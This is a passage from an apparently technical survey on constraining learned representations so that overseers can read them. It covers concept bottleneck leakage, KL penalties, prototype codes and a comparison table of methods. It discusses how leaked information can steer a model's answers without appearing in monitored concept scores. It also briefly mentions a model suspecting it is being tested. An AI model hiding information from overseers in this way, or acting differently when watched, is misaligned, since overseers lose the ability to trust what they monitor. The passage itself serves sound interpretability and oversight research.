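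These labels specify what a score must contain but don't prevent it from containing other information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits. Their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but they removed every four and five from the data. The correct labels were therefore always "no" and couldn't help decide whether a digit was odd or even. A second network given only the two scores still classified digits as odd or even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

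The scores were probabilities that varied slightly with how closely a digit resembled a four or a five, and the second network used those differences. The concept predictor had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so its training had not rewarded it for passing on this information.

Mahinpei and colleagues also gave a model an unlabelled score to hold whatever the labelled ones left out, similar to the extra channel Chu and colleagues had proposed for the maps that concealed photographs. The extra score didn't keep other information out of the labelled scores, and it didn't reliably capture the missing concept. An autoencoder that stored leftover information beside its text would probably need a separate penalty to keep that information out of the text.

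Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added such a penalty for concept scores:

$$\gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j)\big)$$

x is the input, z_j is the score for concept j, c_j is that concept's true label, and γ is the penalty's weight. The reference q is a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The score also has variance 1, so the penalty for a score centred on s is half the squared distance from s to its target. For example, if a nine looks a little like a four and the score for "is a four" is centred on −2 instead of −3, the penalty is 0.5 nats.

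This divergence does constrain meaning, because it compares each input's score with a reference based on the correct label. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about unlabelled features that the scores remove beyond what the labels remove. The table gives their results for recognising object shapes and bird species.

| Model | Leakage, object shape | Accuracy, object shape | Leakage, bird species | Accuracy, bird species |
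|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Light penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Heavy penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The penalty lowers accuracy less when the labels contain more information about the answer. The labelled concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leakage. The bird labels are much more informative, and with them the heavy penalty lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

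*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so forbidding leakage can make a model too inaccurate to use. On this view, some leakage is benign if the model still gives better answers when an expert corrects its concept scores. That standard is reasonable for a doctor using a diagnostic tool, but less reassuring for an overseer who only reads the scores, because the leaked information can affect the answer without appearing under any label.

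Newer models leak to very different degrees. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained each model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carried no information about the image or the answer. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model that doesn't rely on human concept labels leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

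A low leakage figure can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer directly from the image, without using its concepts. Its concept scores therefore didn't explain the answer.

### Letting people choose the level of detail

In all of these methods, the designer decides how much detail the code should hold. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) let the user decide. Their encoder represents each picture with one or more entries from a learned list of prototypes, which people can view as images. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises reconstruction error and the entropy of the choice among prototypes. As the entropy penalty grows, the encoder uses fewer prototypes and merges categories. On pictures of clothing, for instance, T-shirts, pullovers,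 coats, shirts and dresses came to share one prototype.

Entropy controls the rate, and the distortion consists of reconstruction error and wrong predictions. The model's structure limits it to a finite list of prototypes, which makes the code visible to people, who then choose the rate.

When the encoder had to learn a new three-way classification of clothing from one example per class, accuracy rose as the code became simpler, peaked at about 70%, and fell once the code merged items that belonged in different classes. In a user study, people who looked at the prototypes could pick a suitable level of detail for a new task. This shows they understood roughly which distinctions each code made, but not that they could interpret every code correctly.

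Peng and colleagues also tested encoders that limit complexity with a KL penalty against a fixed normal distribution. Because that distribution is the same for every picture, the penalty limits only the rate. An entropy penalty gave better accuracy on new tasks.

### Which constraints secure meaning

| Method | Rate | Distortion | Third constraint | Kind of constraint | Measured price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
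| RECAP | Width of the activation | Language-modelling loss | Probes can read chosen facts | Supervised label | 0.010 nats for 64 words |
| Weight-sparse model | Bits needed to specify the connections | Language-modelling loss | Few nonzero weights | Structural limit | 100–1,000 times more computation |
| Prover-verifier game | Length of the solution | Wrong answers | A smaller model can check the solution | Reader's score, anchored by known answers | 60% accuracy instead of 80% |
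| Ordinary concept bottleneck | Number and precision of scores | Wrong answers | Each score predicts its concept | Supervised label | Little or no accuracy, but scores leak |
| Concept bottleneck with KL penalty | Information in the scores | Wrong answers | Each score depends only on its concept | Divergence from a labelled reference | 2 to 75 percentage points of accuracy |
| Prototype codes | Entropy of the code | Reconstruction error and wrong predictions | People can view every prototype | Structural limit | Loss of finer distinctions |

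These performance losses are measured in different units and come from small models or narrow tasks, so we can't tell from them which method reduces performance least. The loss does seem to depend heavily on what the constraint excludes. Keeping 64 words decodable barely reduces performance because the model can store them alongside everything else, but removing all unlabelled information can ruin performance if the task depends on that information.

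Only the modified concept bottleneck relies on a divergence to control meaning. As with the KL penalty on text, this control depends on the knowledge built into the reference.

That knowledge is hardest to supply for the states overseers care about most, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A limit on connections needs no labels, but people must work out what each connection means. They can then check their interpretation by predicting where the model will fail, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.
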